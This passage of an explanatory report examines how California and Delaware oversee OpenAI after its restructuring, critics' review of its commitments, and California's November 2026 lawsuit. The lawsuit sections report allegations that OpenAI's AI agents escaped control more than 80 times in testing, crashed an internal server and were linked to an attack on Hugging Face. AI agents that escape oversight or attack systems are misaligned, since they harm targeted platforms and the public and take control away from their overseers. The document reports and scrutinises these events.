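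However, the list doesn't include sales of major assets. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for such a sale, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to notify the attorney general unless the deal also involves one of the four changes. OpenAI could therefore sell a valuable data centre or licence with its nonprofit's approval, and California might learn of it only at the next quarterly meeting. Adding asset sales above a fixed value to the list would close most of this gap and leave the decision with OpenAI.

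Zico Kolter chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and is not a director of the company, but he may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly get. Neither state secured a seat at these meetings. Kolter's committee can halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract that gives the committee the right to approve safety decisions, and to advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

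The states therefore rely on the nonprofit to supervise the company. This keeps interference low, but the nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors. At first, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, the appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 raised the number of such directors to two out of 11. That met the agreement's requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

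### What critics say of compliance

The most detailed check is Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update, written by lawyers and campaigners at two advocacy groups. Of the 20 OpenAI commitments they reviewed, they rated five as kept, three as potentially broken, and four as mixed or undecided. They presumed OpenAI was keeping the other eight, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise. Those eight include meeting with the attorneys general, and the frequency and content of those meetings are secret. The reviewers do not allege that OpenAI has sold assets without the nonprofit's approval.

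The three potential breaches concern the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the staff and resources that the company owes the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. On the first, the critics point to the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. This is good evidence of poor judgment, but to show that money influenced the decision, someone would have to see what the decision-makers knew and discussed.

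The committee consists of part-time board members, but the critics found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The contract that sets out what the company must provide is secret. Checking a budget record for such staff would take minutes, and the critics want OpenAI to publish specific figures in its first annual report on its mission.

Some evidence also favours OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. The critics accept this as proof that the committee can use its power, but they want to know when and why it did.

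In May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal on OpenAI's restructuring because of evidence from the same trial. Six months later he sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, not the restructuring.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta filed the suit against the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

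The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

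Part of the dispute is about access to evidence. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief officials without handing over the underlying records. If Bonta's account is right, even an attorney general with regular meetings and a subpoena can struggle to get internal evidence from a reluctant company.

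More broadly, OpenAI argues that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Incidents at Anthropic are some evidence that the problem is common, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions.

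The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

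California sued OpenAI despite having financial reasons not to. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit shows that a state can act against a company that helps its budget, though one case doesn't prove that officials are immune to financial pressure.

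No court had ruled on any of the claims by 17 November. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. The state could use it to obtain records that OpenAI's evaluators can only request, including how much money and compute the company devoted to monitoring its agents. Those figures would bear directly on Bonta's claim that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. But a settlement before trial could keep them private, unless the state made publication one of its terms.
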